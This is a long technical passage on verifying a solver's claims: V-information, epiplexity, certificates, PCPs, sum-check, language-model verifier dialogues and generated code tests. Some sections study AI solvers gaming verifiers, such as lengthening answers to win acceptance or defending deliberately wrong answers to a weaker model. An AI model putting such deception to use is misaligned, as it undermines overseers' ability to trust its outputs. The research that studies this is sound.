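R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its rules can fit pure noise in a sample of size N. It usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes about four times as many cases. The theorem covers the difference between the V-entropies with and without evidence, and the same argument gives a similar bound for the gain from Z.

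The condition on B excludes rules that ever give the truth a probability of zero, since the penalty would be infinite. If every rule gives the truth a probability of at least 1%, B is 6.64 bits. At 95% confidence, reducing the second term alone to 0.1 bits then takes about 130,000 cases. The bound allows for the worst case and real errors are often smaller, but it gives an idea of how many cases a guarantee requires.

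For each of those cases, somebody must establish the value of C by other means. This is easy for puzzles with stored answers but hard for research proofs or large programs, where help would be most useful to a verifier. A researcher who estimates the gain on easy problems and applies it to hard ones is assuming that the gains are similar, which the theorem doesn't show.

The guarantee also requires a family of limited complexity, because a very simple family may miss the relation between Z and C, and a very rich one can fit chance patterns in the sample. Frey and Ethayarajh add that training a large language model is not guaranteed to find the best rule, so the estimate assumes that the trained model is close to it. The estimated gain can therefore be too high or too low. For example, it is too high if training makes poor use of X and Y but good use of Z.

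Overtraining can distort the estimate of usable information well before it greatly reduces accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them after each of ten passes through the data. After the tenth pass, the estimate was at its lowest for every model, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models still gave most of the probability to the correct label, but a smaller share than before.

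Because of sampling error, an estimate can fall slightly below zero even when the true value cannot. *Data Checklist* therefore treats anything under 0.01 bits as zero. This is reasonable for its tests, which describe a particular dataset. Under the assumptions above, the second term of the bound would require about 13 million cases to guarantee such a small margin for new cases from the same source.

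### An average over one source

V-information is an average over a particular joint distribution of problems, solutions and intermediate outputs. The pointwise value of the same text can also change with the distribution. In an example from Ethayarajh and colleagues, "That was great!" has a different value among restaurant reviews than among film reviews. If the intermediate outputs come from a different source, the old estimate no longer applies.

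This can happen even when the solver is honest. Suppose the verifier in the parity example has learned from accurate running parities. It gives a 99% chance of being right to a claim that matches the last running parity and a 1% chance to a claim that doesn't. Now suppose a new solver makes mistakes in its running parities and gives the last one as its answer, so that half its claims are wrong. Each claim matches the last running parity even when both are wrong, so the verifier gives every claim a 99% chance of being right. Its average penalty rises to 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit if it had ignored Z and reported 1/2.

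Usable information can also come from accidental cues. In SNLI, each case has a premise, a hypothesis and a label for whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The label should depend on both sentences, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the hypothesis alone gave BERT 0.55 to 0.59 bits on average for the three labels, about half of what it got from the full pair. The people who wrote the hypotheses had habits that revealed the labels. A verifier that relied on these habits would do well on SNLI but fail on hypotheses by writers with other habits.

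A solver rewarded for getting its answers accepted may change the features that a verifier relies on. *Data Checklist* reports that differences in length carry usable information in datasets of human preferences between two answers. Suppose that half of a solver's answers are correct, and that 70% of the correct ones but only 30% of the wrong ones are long. Length then gives a verifier 0.12 bits of information about correctness. If the solver starts making all its answers long because long ones are accepted, length gives 0 bits, and a verifier that still relies on it will accept more wrong answers than before.

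Frey and Ethayarajh looked for this kind of adaptation in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, then measured how much information about these decisions a smaller language model could use from the listings. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the amount rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no corresponding change.

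The data are observational, so they cannot prove that sellers were writing for AI systems, although the rise remained after controls for product and seller. They also concern the model's decision, not the quality of the product. A verifier has to distinguish the two, because a text can become more informative about the verdict it will receive but no more informative about C.

Results from a related problem suggest that a solver that has learned to hide its mistakes from one verifier may not hide them from a verifier of a different kind. Xu and colleagues studied methods that train a data representation to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a neural network that tries to recover it. On three datasets, the methods worked against the type of network used in training, but other types usually recovered more information about the attribute. This is a reason to use a second verifier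 with different weaknesses, but it gives no guarantee, since the solver can adapt to both. A guarantee against every solver requires soundness, which an average result cannot establish.

### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another measure for bounded observers, based on how much structure they can learn from data. The definition uses programs that assign probabilities to possible datasets within a time limit T. Each program has a length in bits, and its probabilities determine the average number of bits needed to encode the dataset D. For the program that minimizes the sum of these two numbers, the first is the epiplexity of D, written S_T(D), and the second is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(D). Epiplexity represents the patterns that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy represents what still looks random.

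A random string has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any other program does. The same holds for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches k random bits into a longer string of n bits. The output's Shannon entropy is only k bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its entropy for a polynomial-time observer is close to n.

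They also trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a fixed updating rule. With one rule the models soon learned everything, and with another they made no progress, so both datasets had little epiplexity. A third rule produced partly predictable patterns that the models kept learning throughout training, so its dataset had high epiplexity.

Epiplexity does not depend on a particular task, so by itself it does not measure whether Z helps to decide C. Finzi and colleagues also define conditional versions, which can take C as the target. Suppose there are 1,000 parity claims and the time limit is replaced with a limit of 8 symbols per claim, which the definition permits. Without Z, no program can predict which claims are right, so encoding C takes 1,000 bits. With honest running parities, a short program that compares two symbols reduces this to zero.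 The whole benefit of Z appears as a drop in the time-bounded entropy, which here plays the same role as V-entropy. The epiplexity changes only by the length of the short program.

Epiplexity also accounts for the length of the checking rule, whereas V-information takes the best rule in V, however long it is. Suppose a solver supplies a proof in a formal language that a 10,000-line program can check. If V contains that program, the gain in V-information is the same as if a one-line comparison were enough. Conditional epiplexity counts the program's length, which matters to a verifier that must first learn or build the checker. If the verifier already has the checker, conditional epiplexity can take that into account and add almost nothing for it.

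High epiplexity does not by itself show that an intermediate output is good. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, either the moves followed by the final board or the board followed by the moves. A reader can work out the board from the moves by a simple procedure, but must infer how the game went when given the board first. Given enough computation, the models showed both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity for the board-first format. That format may be better for training because it forces the model to learn more about chess, but someone checking a claim about the final position would rather have the moves first.

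Epiplexity is also harder to estimate than V-information. The quick method uses the area between a model's training-loss curve and its final loss, but the argument for it is heuristic. The rigorous method is typically two to ten times slower. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally gives a signal for each batch of training data that takes little compute. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that concerns the structure available in principle, regardless of how learning proceeds. V-information has the same limitation because it is defined by the best rule in the family, even if the verifier hasn't learned that rule.

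## Certificates and interactive proofs

If whoever wrote Z could be mistaken or dishonest, the verifier needs a sound check, meaning one that rejects every wrong solution no matter what Z contains. Certificates such as the completed Sudoku grid make a sound check possible.

### Which verdict has a certificate

Computer scientists call the class of claims with such certificates NP, for nondeterministic polynomial time. A kind of claim belongs to NP if it has a checking procedure that accepts at least one certificate for every true claim (strict completeness) and no certificate for any false claim (strict soundness). The procedure's running time and the length of the certificates must be polynomial in the length of the claim.

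The standard example is satisfiability. Given a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", the solver claims that some assignment of values makes the formula true. That assignment is the certificate, because the verifier can substitute the values and evaluate the formula. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible assignments, but the verifier checks only the one it is given. Woodcock and colleagues explain that, by the Cook–Levin theorem, a computer can translate every NP problem into satisfiability in polynomial time.

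The definition requires certificates only for true claims. Suppose the solver claims that no assignment satisfies the formula. A single satisfying assignment would refute this, but no known kind of short certificate would confirm it in every case. The solver could list all assignments and show where each one fails, but the list doubles in length with every added variable. If short certificates existed for all unsatisfiable formulas, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal.

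The solver's claim therefore determines whether a short certificate can prove it right or prove it wrong. A satisfying assignment, for example, proves an answer of "satisfiable" right and an answer of "unsatisfiable" wrong. A claim that a program works on every input is like an answer of "unsatisfiable", since one failing input refutes it. The same is true of Jessicat's reversed cases, in which a short proof can show that an output is bad but not that it is good.

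Some problems have short certificates for both yes and no answers. Suppose a manager has a list of the jobs each of 50 workers can do, and claims that every worker can take a different job. An assignment of workers to jobs that fits the list proves the claim. If no such assignment exists, a theorem by Philip Hall guarantees that some group of workers can do fewer jobs between them than the group has members, and naming that group disproves the claim.

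### One false step among sixteen

An NP certificate is sound for a verifier that reads all of it. The verifier in the parity example may read only 8 of the 33 symbols. This limit didn't matter with an honest solver, because comparing the last running parity with the announced bit took two reads and always gave the right verdict.

A dishonest solver can defeat that comparison with one false step. Suppose it announces the wrong parity, reports the first eight running parities correctly, flips the ninth, and then applies the rule correctly to the false value. All later entries are wrong, but each follows from the one before, and the last matches the announced bit.

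The verifier can respond by checking steps as well as the endpoint. Checking the endpoint takes two reads, and checking a step takes three (one bit of X and the running parities before and after it), so checking the endpoint and two different steps chosen at random uses all 8 reads. This catches the fault with probability 2/16, or 12.5%, so the verifier accepts the false claim 87.5% of the time. Reducing that rate below 5% would take 23 independent repetitions and up to 184 reads, while computing the parity directly takes only 17.

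The verifier can use its 8 reads better by checking longer stretches. It needs only the running parities after the 7th and 13th bits, which divide X into stretches of seven, six and three bits. It picks one stretch at random and reads its bits and the reported parities at its ends, using the announced bit as the final parity. This takes at most 8 reads. If the announced parity is wrong, at least one stretch is inconsistent, so the verifier catches the solver with probability at least 1/3.

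No other design of Z can raise this above 8/17, or 47%, unless the verifier sometimes rejects honest solvers. Suppose we take a true claim with its honest Z and change one of the 17 symbols of X and Y at random. The claim is now false, but the solver can present the same Z. A verifier that would have accepted the original claim detects the change only if it reads the changed symbol, which happens with probability at most 8/17. This limit arises because the verifier reads so little of the problem. Much better checks exist if it may read the whole problem and only the proof is too long to read.

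### Proofs that a verifier can check in a few places

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a certificate in a format that spreads errors out. The verifier reads the whole claim, flips some coins and uses them to choose a few places in the proof. It always accepts a true claim with its proper proof, and it accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, whatever the proof contains. The PCP theorem, proved in 1992, says that every claim in NP has such a proof. In the notation that Woodcock and colleagues use,

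NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)).

For a claim of length n, the number of coin flips grows only with the logarithm of n, and the number of bits read from the proof doesn't grow at all. With c · log₂ n flips there are only nᶜ outcomes, so the verifier can consult only polynomially many places in the proof, which limits how long the proof needs to be. Repeating the check k times reduces the probability of false acceptance to 2⁻ᵏ. Johan Håstad showed in 1997 that three bits per check are enough if the verifier tolerates a chance of false acceptance slightly above 1/2 and a small chance of rejecting a correct proof.

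A simplified case shows how an encoding can spread an error. Suppose the ordinary certificate is a string of bits that must satisfy 100 equations, each of which says whether certain bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. A false certificate may violate just one equation, so checking a random equation would catch it only 1% of the time. The verifier instead flips a coin for each equation and adds together the equations whose coins come up heads. If any equation fails, the sum fails with probability exactly 1/2, because the coin for a failed equation determines whether its error enters the sum.

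Checking the combined equation requires the parity of a subset of the string's bits, which may include half of them. So that the verifier doesn't have to read them all, the solver writes out a table with the parity of every subset. The verifier then looks up one entry.

A dishonest solver could fill the table with anything, so the verifier also tests whether it comes from a single string. It picks two random subsets of positions and reads their entries, along with the entry for the set of positions in exactly one of them. In a proper table, the first two entries add up to the third. A table that differs from every proper one in a tenth of its entries fails this test at least a tenth of the time. To guard against a few remaining bad entries, the verifier computes the entry it wants by reading two others that should add up to it, each at a random position.

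The table is exponentially long, with 2ᵐ entries for an m-bit string, or about a million for 20 bits and 10³⁰ for 100 bits. Equations of this kind are also easy to solve without help. Equations with products of bits can express any NP claim, but they need an even longer table. Woodcock and colleagues describe a simplified version of the theorem that accepts exponentially long proofs. The full theorem keeps proofs polynomial in length by encoding the certificate with low-degree polynomials instead of subset parities.

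Some extra length may be unavoidable. *Target-Dependent Local Verification* (Li, 2026) studies a related task, in which a verifier must be able to check any single bit of a K-bit string by reading a few places in one proof. If each check reads two places, chosen in advance, and accepts a wrong value at most half the time, Li's bound implies that the proof's length must grow at least as fast as K¹·¹, ignoring logarithmic factors. If each check reads only one place, the proof is binary and the error is below 1/2, the length must grow exponentially. Both bounds assume that the verifier's choice of tests does not already reveal almost the whole string.

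### Sum-check with an honest and a dishonest solver

The solver can answer questions about a huge table instead of writing it out. Thaler (2023) describes a traditional proof in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* as a static object that a reader checks step by step. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks random questions, and the solver must commit to each answer before it learns the next question.

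The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented, is the central example. It verifies the sum of a polynomial over all combinations of 0 and 1 for its variables. With n variables the sum has 2ⁿ terms, but the verifier only has to evaluate the polynomial once. The protocol works in a finite field, such as the numbers 0 to 16 with arithmetic modulo 17, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. Take the polynomial

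g(u, v) = u²v + 2u + 3v + 1.

Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 1, 4, 3 and 7, so the true sum is 15. An honest solver claims 15, and the protocol runs as follows.

1. The solver sums over v only and sends the result, s₁(u) = g(u,0) + g(u,1) = u² + 4u + 5.
2. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) equals the claimed sum. The values are 5 and 10, so it does.
3. The verifier draws a random number from the field, say 3, and sends it to the solver. It computes s₁(3) = 26, which is 9 modulo 17. The solver must now show that g(3,0) + g(3,1) = 9.
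4. The solver sends s₂(v) = g(3,v) = 12v + 7.
5. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) is 9. The values are 7 and 19, which add up to 26, or 9 modulo 17.
6. The verifier draws another random number, say 4, and computes s₂(4) = 55, which is 4 modulo 17. It then evaluates g(3,4) itself, also gets 4, and accepts.

Now suppose the solver claims that the sum is 16. It cannot send the true s₁, because the values of s₁ at 0 and 1 add up to 15. It sends a false polynomial such as 2u² + 7u + 12, whose values there are 12 and 4 modulo 17, and so passes the first check. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at no more than two points, and this one agrees with s₁ only at u = 2 and u = 12. If the verifier draws 2 or 12, which happens with probability 2/17, the solver can answer honestly from then on and the verifier will accept the false sum.

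If the verifier draws 3 again, the false polynomial gives 51, or 0 modulo 17, where the true value is 9. The solver must then defend another false claim, that g(3,0) + g(3,1) = 0. It sends 13v + 2, which equals 2 at v = 0 and 15 at v = 1, for a sum of 0 modulo 17. This line agrees with the true one, 12v + 7, only at v = 5. If the verifier draws 4, the false line gives 3, but the verifier computes g(3,4) = 4 and rejects.

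This solver gets away with its lie with probability 2/17 + (15/17)(1/17) = 49/289, or 17.0%. The general bound, which Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, proves by induction on the number of variables, is

soundness error ≤ (d₁ + … + dₙ) / |F|,

where dᵢ is the degree of the polynomial in its ith variable and |F| is the size of the field. Here it gives 3/17, or 17.6%.

The verifier gains nothing from the protocol when the sum has only four terms. But with 30 variables of degree 3 each, the sum has more than a billion terms, and the verifier needs only 30 short rounds and one evaluation to check it. In a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, the verifier then accepts a false claim with probability at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

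The solver must send each polynomial before it learns the verifier's challenge. If it could predict that the verifier would draw 3, it could send a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at 3. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which Woodcock and colleagues describe, removes the need for interaction by computing each challenge from the previous messages with a hash function, whose output is hard to predict. A solver could still try many false messages until one produced a challenge that let it pass, so the guarantee holds only against solvers with limited computing power.

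### What interaction adds, and what it costs the solver

Sum-check can verify that a formula is unsatisfiable, for which no short certificate is known. Replacing "not a" with 1 − a, "a and b" with ab, and "a or b" with a + b − ab turns the formula into a polynomial that is 1 for every satisfying assignment and 0 for every other. Its sum over all assignments is therefore the number of satisfying assignments, and a solver that claims there are none must convince the verifier that this sum is zero. For a formula with n variables, the field must have more than 2ⁿ elements, so that a positive number of assignments cannot equal zero in the field. For a formula with 300 variables, the verifier needs only 300 rounds.

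In 1992, Adi Shamir extended this result to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Interaction achieves this only when the verifier uses randomness. Otherwise, the solver could predict the whole conversation and write it down in advance, and the transcript would be an ordinary NP certificate.

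These theorems put no limit on the solver's work. An honest solver has to know sums over 2²⁹⁹ assignments to send its first message about the 300-variable formula. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) points out that the solver in an interactive proof may need more than polynomial time even for problems that are easy to solve. That would make the method useless for delegating ordinary computations to a server.

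Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced the GKR protocol in 2008. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) presents it as a way to verify computations with both parties running in polynomial time. The protocol represents the computation as a layered circuit of addition and multiplication gates. The server makes a claim about the circuit's output. The verifier uses sum-check to reduce this to a claim about a single randomly chosen symbol in an encoding of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until only a claim about the input remains.

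The verifier can check that last claim itself. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (Thaler, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) implements a version in which the verifier reads the input once beforehand and computes one random symbol of the input's encoding, which it keeps secret. Changing a single input value changes almost every symbol of the encoding, so a server that has made a false claim anywhere must either contradict itself or end with a claim about the secret symbol that is probably wrong. The verifier stores very little, but it must read the entire input, which the parity verifier cannot do with its 8 reads.

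Thaler and colleagues used graphics processors to make the server 40 to 120 times faster than in an earlier implementation, but it still took 100 to 500 times as long as doing the computation without a proof. Ten years later, Woodcock and colleagues reported that working systems appeared to be limited to smaller computations, mainly because of the resources the server needed.

Sum-check also requires exactness, because it checks whether field elements are equal. Much practical computing, including neural networks, uses rounded floating-point numbers instead. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues generalise the protocol to claims that a sum is approximately right. Each check allows an error of δ, and the chance of catching a false claim depends on how large its error is compared with δ.

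Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that the server ran the specified program on the specified input. Woodcock and colleagues distinguish this from program verification, which checks whether the program is the right one. If the program is a language model and the input is a medical question, the proof shows that the answer came from that model, but the answer may still be wrong.

### Conditions for a person questioning a language model

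To check the answer itself, the verifier has to question its content. Zhang and colleagues work out when this can give a guarantee, with a language model as the solver and a person as the verifier. For every check that is to count as evidence, they require two numbers in advance. One is q, the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly. The other is c, the lowest probability that the person does so. Both must hold whatever the model answers and whatever either side has said before, even if the model words its answers to make the check harder. A false claim then passes with probability at most

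q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The verifier keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, where q̄ is an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes the check. If a check fails, the score drops to zero and the verifier rejects the claim. The verifier accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the false acceptance rate it tolerates. For a false claim, the average score never rises above 1, because each check multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise sets it to zero. If δ is 1/20, for example, the score must reach 20, and a score that averages at most 1 does so with probability at most 1/20. The probability of false acceptance therefore stays at or below δ, even if the rounds are not independent and the verifier adapts its questions to the answers.

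Accepting a correct claim requires a careful verifier and, in each round, an adequate answer from the model, which it gives with probability at least a. After K rounds, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is the product of all the a's and c's, so it falls with every extra check. A review therefore needs enough rounds to expose false claims, but few enough that correct ones are still likely to be accepted. In one example, q is 0.2, the model's answers are always adequate, and c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 per round. To keep false acceptance below 10% and false rejection below 20%, the verifier must plan between 2 and 11 checks.

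Whether such a range exists depends mostly on q. In the matrix example, the randomised check is Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation AB = C by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. It catches even a single wrong entry at least half the time, for the same reason that the random sum of equations works in the PCP example.

The conference schedule, with its 100 requirements, has no such encoding, and following up on the model's answers makes the review even longer. Zhang and colleagues find that if the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, reducing false acceptance to 5% takes 332 passed checks when every question is a random check. When only one question in five is a random check, the number rises to 1,663, because the follow-up questions provide no guarantee.

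Most arguments in ordinary language don't come with a complete list of requirements. If a model writes five paragraphs defending a diagnosis, nobody can say how likely a random question is to expose an error, so q is unknown. Zhang and colleagues assume the bounds and offer no method for deriving them from free conversation. They contrast their approach with protocols by Chen, Kalai and Xi, in which an algorithm verifies the solution and occasionally uses a person's judgment. Those protocols avoid the problem of human error by defining the person's judgments as correct.

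### Two language models in conversation

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) also tested the format without the guarantees. One language model, the solver, answers a multiple-choice question, and another, the verifier, questions the answer. The solver gives its answer with three to five separately checkable sub-claims and a short line of reasoning. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest sub-claim, and the solver may defend it or change its answer. The verifier has up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the solver has never changed it.

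The value of q is unknown for every check in this dialogue. Under the standard instructions, the verifier should accept reasoning that is logically sound and internally consistent, so a coherent argument from a false fact can pass unless the verifier knows the fact is false.

The main experiment used 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the solver and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. Sedoc and colleagues report two sets of results for this pair. In their main comparison, the verifier accepted 77% of answers without a change, and 84.2% of those were correct. In the runs they use for significance tests, it accepted 54.5%, and 93.5% of those were correct, compared with 51.1% of the remaining answers. Acceptance was a useful sign of correctness in both sets, but the results can vary considerably between runs.

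Zhang and colleagues later split results from this project by whether the solver's first answer was right, which gives rough counterparts to soundness and completeness. The table also lists the factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds that the first answer is correct. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, of which they used 513.

| Solver and verifier | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted | Correct first answers accepted | Factor |
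|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (14.9%) | 101 of 151 (66.9%) | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 83 of 153 (54.2%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 109 of 190 (57.4%) | 1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 134 of 417 (32.1%) | 24 of 96 (25.0%) | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 110 of 298 (36.9%) | 158 of 215 (73.5%) | 2.0 |

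On GPQA, acceptance by Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini was good evidence that an answer was correct, but both verifiers failed to accept a third or more of the correct answers. The Gemini solver made only eight mistakes, too few to estimate the factor reliably.

A simpler method did about as well on these questions. Sedoc and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from Sonnet and kept an answer only when all eight agreed. This happened on 72% of questions, and the agreed answer was right 91.5% of the time. The method took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the dialogue. The two methods made partly different mistakes. A stricter verifier, instructed to challenge by default, withheld 8 of the 12 unanimous wrong answers, but also 27 correct ones. When both methods approved an answer, it was correct 96.3% of the time.

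On HLE, Haiku's acceptance became slightly misleading, since 15.2% of the Sonnet answers it accepted were correct, compared with 22.3% of the rest. The 95% interval for the difference, −13.9 to +0.1 percentage points, just includes zero, but the results give no sign that Haiku's acceptance was informative on these questions. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the verifier challenges what it partly understands and accepts what it cannot judge at all. This would explain the reversal, but they did not test it directly.

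A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still produced a useful signal on the same questions, so the questions' difficulty alone does not explain the failure. The verifier seems to need enough knowledge to recognise a bad answer to its own challenge. For this stronger pair, accepted answers were 49 points more accurate than the others in mathematics but 24 points less accurate in engineering, although engineering had only 25 questions.

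Calculating the difference in accuracy between accepted and other answers requires an answer key, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so Sedoc and colleagues are wrong to describe the reversal as a warning that works without knowledge of the correct answers. A user with new questions sees only which answers Haiku accepted. To find out whether those verdicts are informative, the user needs a sample of similar questions with known answers.

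All these solvers were trying to answer correctly. To test dishonesty, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false defences, or 6.1%. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 14.9% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, but this doesn't show that lies are easier to catch, because honest mistakes occur mainly on questions that are hard for Sonnet, and probably harder for Haiku, while the assigned lies covered every question, including the easy ones.

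## Test cases

When the solution is a program, the verifier can run it instead of following an argument that it works. A test case consists of an input, an execution of the program on that input, and an expected output. The program passes if its actual output matches the expected one.

Suppose a solver must write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The solver forgets the exception, so the function returns "yes" for every year divisible by 4. A test with the input 1900 and the expected output "no" exposes the fault.

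### Input, execution and expected output

Running a program on a test input saves the verifier from reasoning through the code. A verifier that can't read the programming language, or can't keep a thousand lines in mind, only has to compare the program's output with the expected output.

A well-chosen test input can spare the verifier a long search. The faulty function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a tester who tries only recent years will never catch the fault. Only three years in each 400-year cycle expose it, so a randomly chosen year has a 0.75% chance of doing so, and a tester needs 306 random tests for a 90% chance of catching it. A tester who thinks of century years needs only one or two.

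Running a program shows the verifier what it does, but a test case also needs an expected output, which is the output the problem requires. Working this out from the task description can be as hard as solving the task. A tester who has also forgotten the exception will write "yes" as the expected output for 1900, so the faulty function will pass and a correct one will fail.

Testers can sometimes check a property that every correct program has instead of checking the exact output. For example, the calendar repeats every 400 years, so the function must return the same result for 1900 and 2300. Testers don't need to know whether either year is a leap year to run this test, but the faulty function passes it by returning "yes" for both. A stronger property is that any 400 consecutive years include 97 leap years, and the faulty function fails this test because it classifies 100 of them as leap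 years.

### What a failure or a pass shows

A correct program gives an acceptable output for every valid input, so a single failing test proves the program is wrong. This assumes that the input is valid, the expected output is correct, the comparison allows for other acceptable outputs, and the test ran properly.

Passing a test shows only that the program is right for one input. Passing a series of tests is stronger evidence if the tests were likely to catch a fault. Suppose that 30% of programs are faulty, that correct programs pass every test, and that each of ten tests catches a given fault with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A faulty program then passes all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Out of 1,000 programs, all 700 correct ones and about 8.5 of the 300 faulty ones pass. The probability that a program that passes all ten tests is faulty is therefore 8.5/708.5,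 or 1.2%.

If half of the faulty programs result from a misreading of the task that the test writer shares, the tests cannot catch those 150. About 4 of the other 150 faulty programs also pass, so the probability of a fault after a clean pass is now about 154/854, or 18%. A thousand tests based on the same misreading would reduce this only to 17.6%. If shared misreadings caused only a tenth of the faulty programs, the original ten tests would reduce it to 5.1%.

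Even without a misreading, if all ten tests catch the same 30% of faults, 23% of the programs that pass all ten are faulty, the same share as after one test.

Wrong expected outputs also cause false rejections. If each test's expected output has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a correct program fails at least one of ten tests 18% of the time. In the example without shared misreadings, about 30% of the rejected programs would then be correct.

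### Inputs for faults that are hard to find

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generates tests for programming contests, where a program must be correct and fast. One example asks for the sum of the path lengths from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program adds each path separately, so its running time grows with the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so the program handles them quickly. It becomes too slow on a long chain, where each node has only one child, but a random generator will almost never produce one.

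The language model GPT-4o produced several kinds of input. For each problem, it wrote ten small inputs directly, then wrote programs to generate larger random ones. If a problem had categories of answer, such as "yes" and "no", it wrote a separate generator for each category. It also described flawed solutions to the problem, identified when they would fail, and wrote generators for those cases. Another generated program removed invalid inputs.

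The expected outputs came from up to eight correct programs written by human contestants. Two of these programs had to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. About a quarter of the problems also needed a special function to compare outputs, because more than one output could be right.

The resulting dataset, HardTests, covers 26,600 problems. He et al. evaluated its tests on 1,253 of these, using ten programs per problem from each of three language models and official verdicts on whether each program was correct. They measured precision, the percentage of accepted programs that are correct, and recall, the percentage of correct programs that the tests accept. The table shows results for programs by the weakest of the three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. TACO and CodeContests are older datasets. The overall figures are averages over four difficulty levels.

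| Tests | Precision, overall | Recall, overall | Precision, hardest level | Recall, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0 | 79.0 | 17.8 | 90 |
| CodeContests | 51.6 | 86.0 | 10.8 | 100 |
| HardTests, only inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly | 42.4 | 92.3 | 8.0 | 95 |
| HardTests, all inputs | 79.2 | 91.7 | 55.9 | 95 |

On the hardest problems, adding the generated inputs left recall unchanged and raised precision from 8.0% to 55.9%. For every 95 correct programs accepted, the number of wrong ones accepted fell from about 1,100 to 75, but 44% of the accepted programs were still wrong. A weak solver writes few correct programs for such problems, so even a small share of its wrong programs can be nearly as numerous as the correct ones. With programs by GPT-4o, a stronger solver, the same tests had a precision of 82.4%.

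HardTests' advantage over TACO depends on the kind of mistake solvers make. For programs by human contestants, TACO had slightly higher precision (81.5% against 79.1%), though it also rejected more correct programs. He et al. point out that 30.0% of the language models' wrong programs were too slow, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human ones, and large inputs are especially good at catching slow programs.

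He and colleagues also used the tests to provide rewards for training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 5,000 problems, then evaluated the copies on 105 new ones. With ten attempts at each new problem, the untrained model solved 56.2%, the copy trained with TACO's tests solved 57.1%, and the copy trained with HardTests solved 64.8%. With a single attempt, the three scores were within 2.5 points of one another, too close to distinguish on so few problems.

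The method needs correct programs to supply the expected outputs, so it shows how much good inputs can achieve once those outputs are available. A verifier with a new problem has no such programs and must get the expected outputs elsewhere, often from the same model that wrote the solution.

### Tests from a model that has seen the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, examined what happens when a language model writes a program and then the tests for it. They had five models attempt tasks from three Python benchmarks ten times each. Of the programs that gave wrong outputs, they excluded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests and, for each task, kept the one that failed the fewest, so the remaining faults were unusually hard to find. A generated set of tests counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its tests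 failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults. Tests it wrote in a new conversation, from the task description alone, detected about 25%. All five models showed this pattern, with differences of 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

Tests were no less thorough when the models saw the code. With or without it, the tests usually ran more than 95% of the program's lines, and the models often wrote more tests when they had it. Konstantinou and colleagues also recorded how often the tests triggered a fault, meaning that the faulty program and the reference solution gave different outputs for a test's input, whatever output the test expected. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, but they detected the most.

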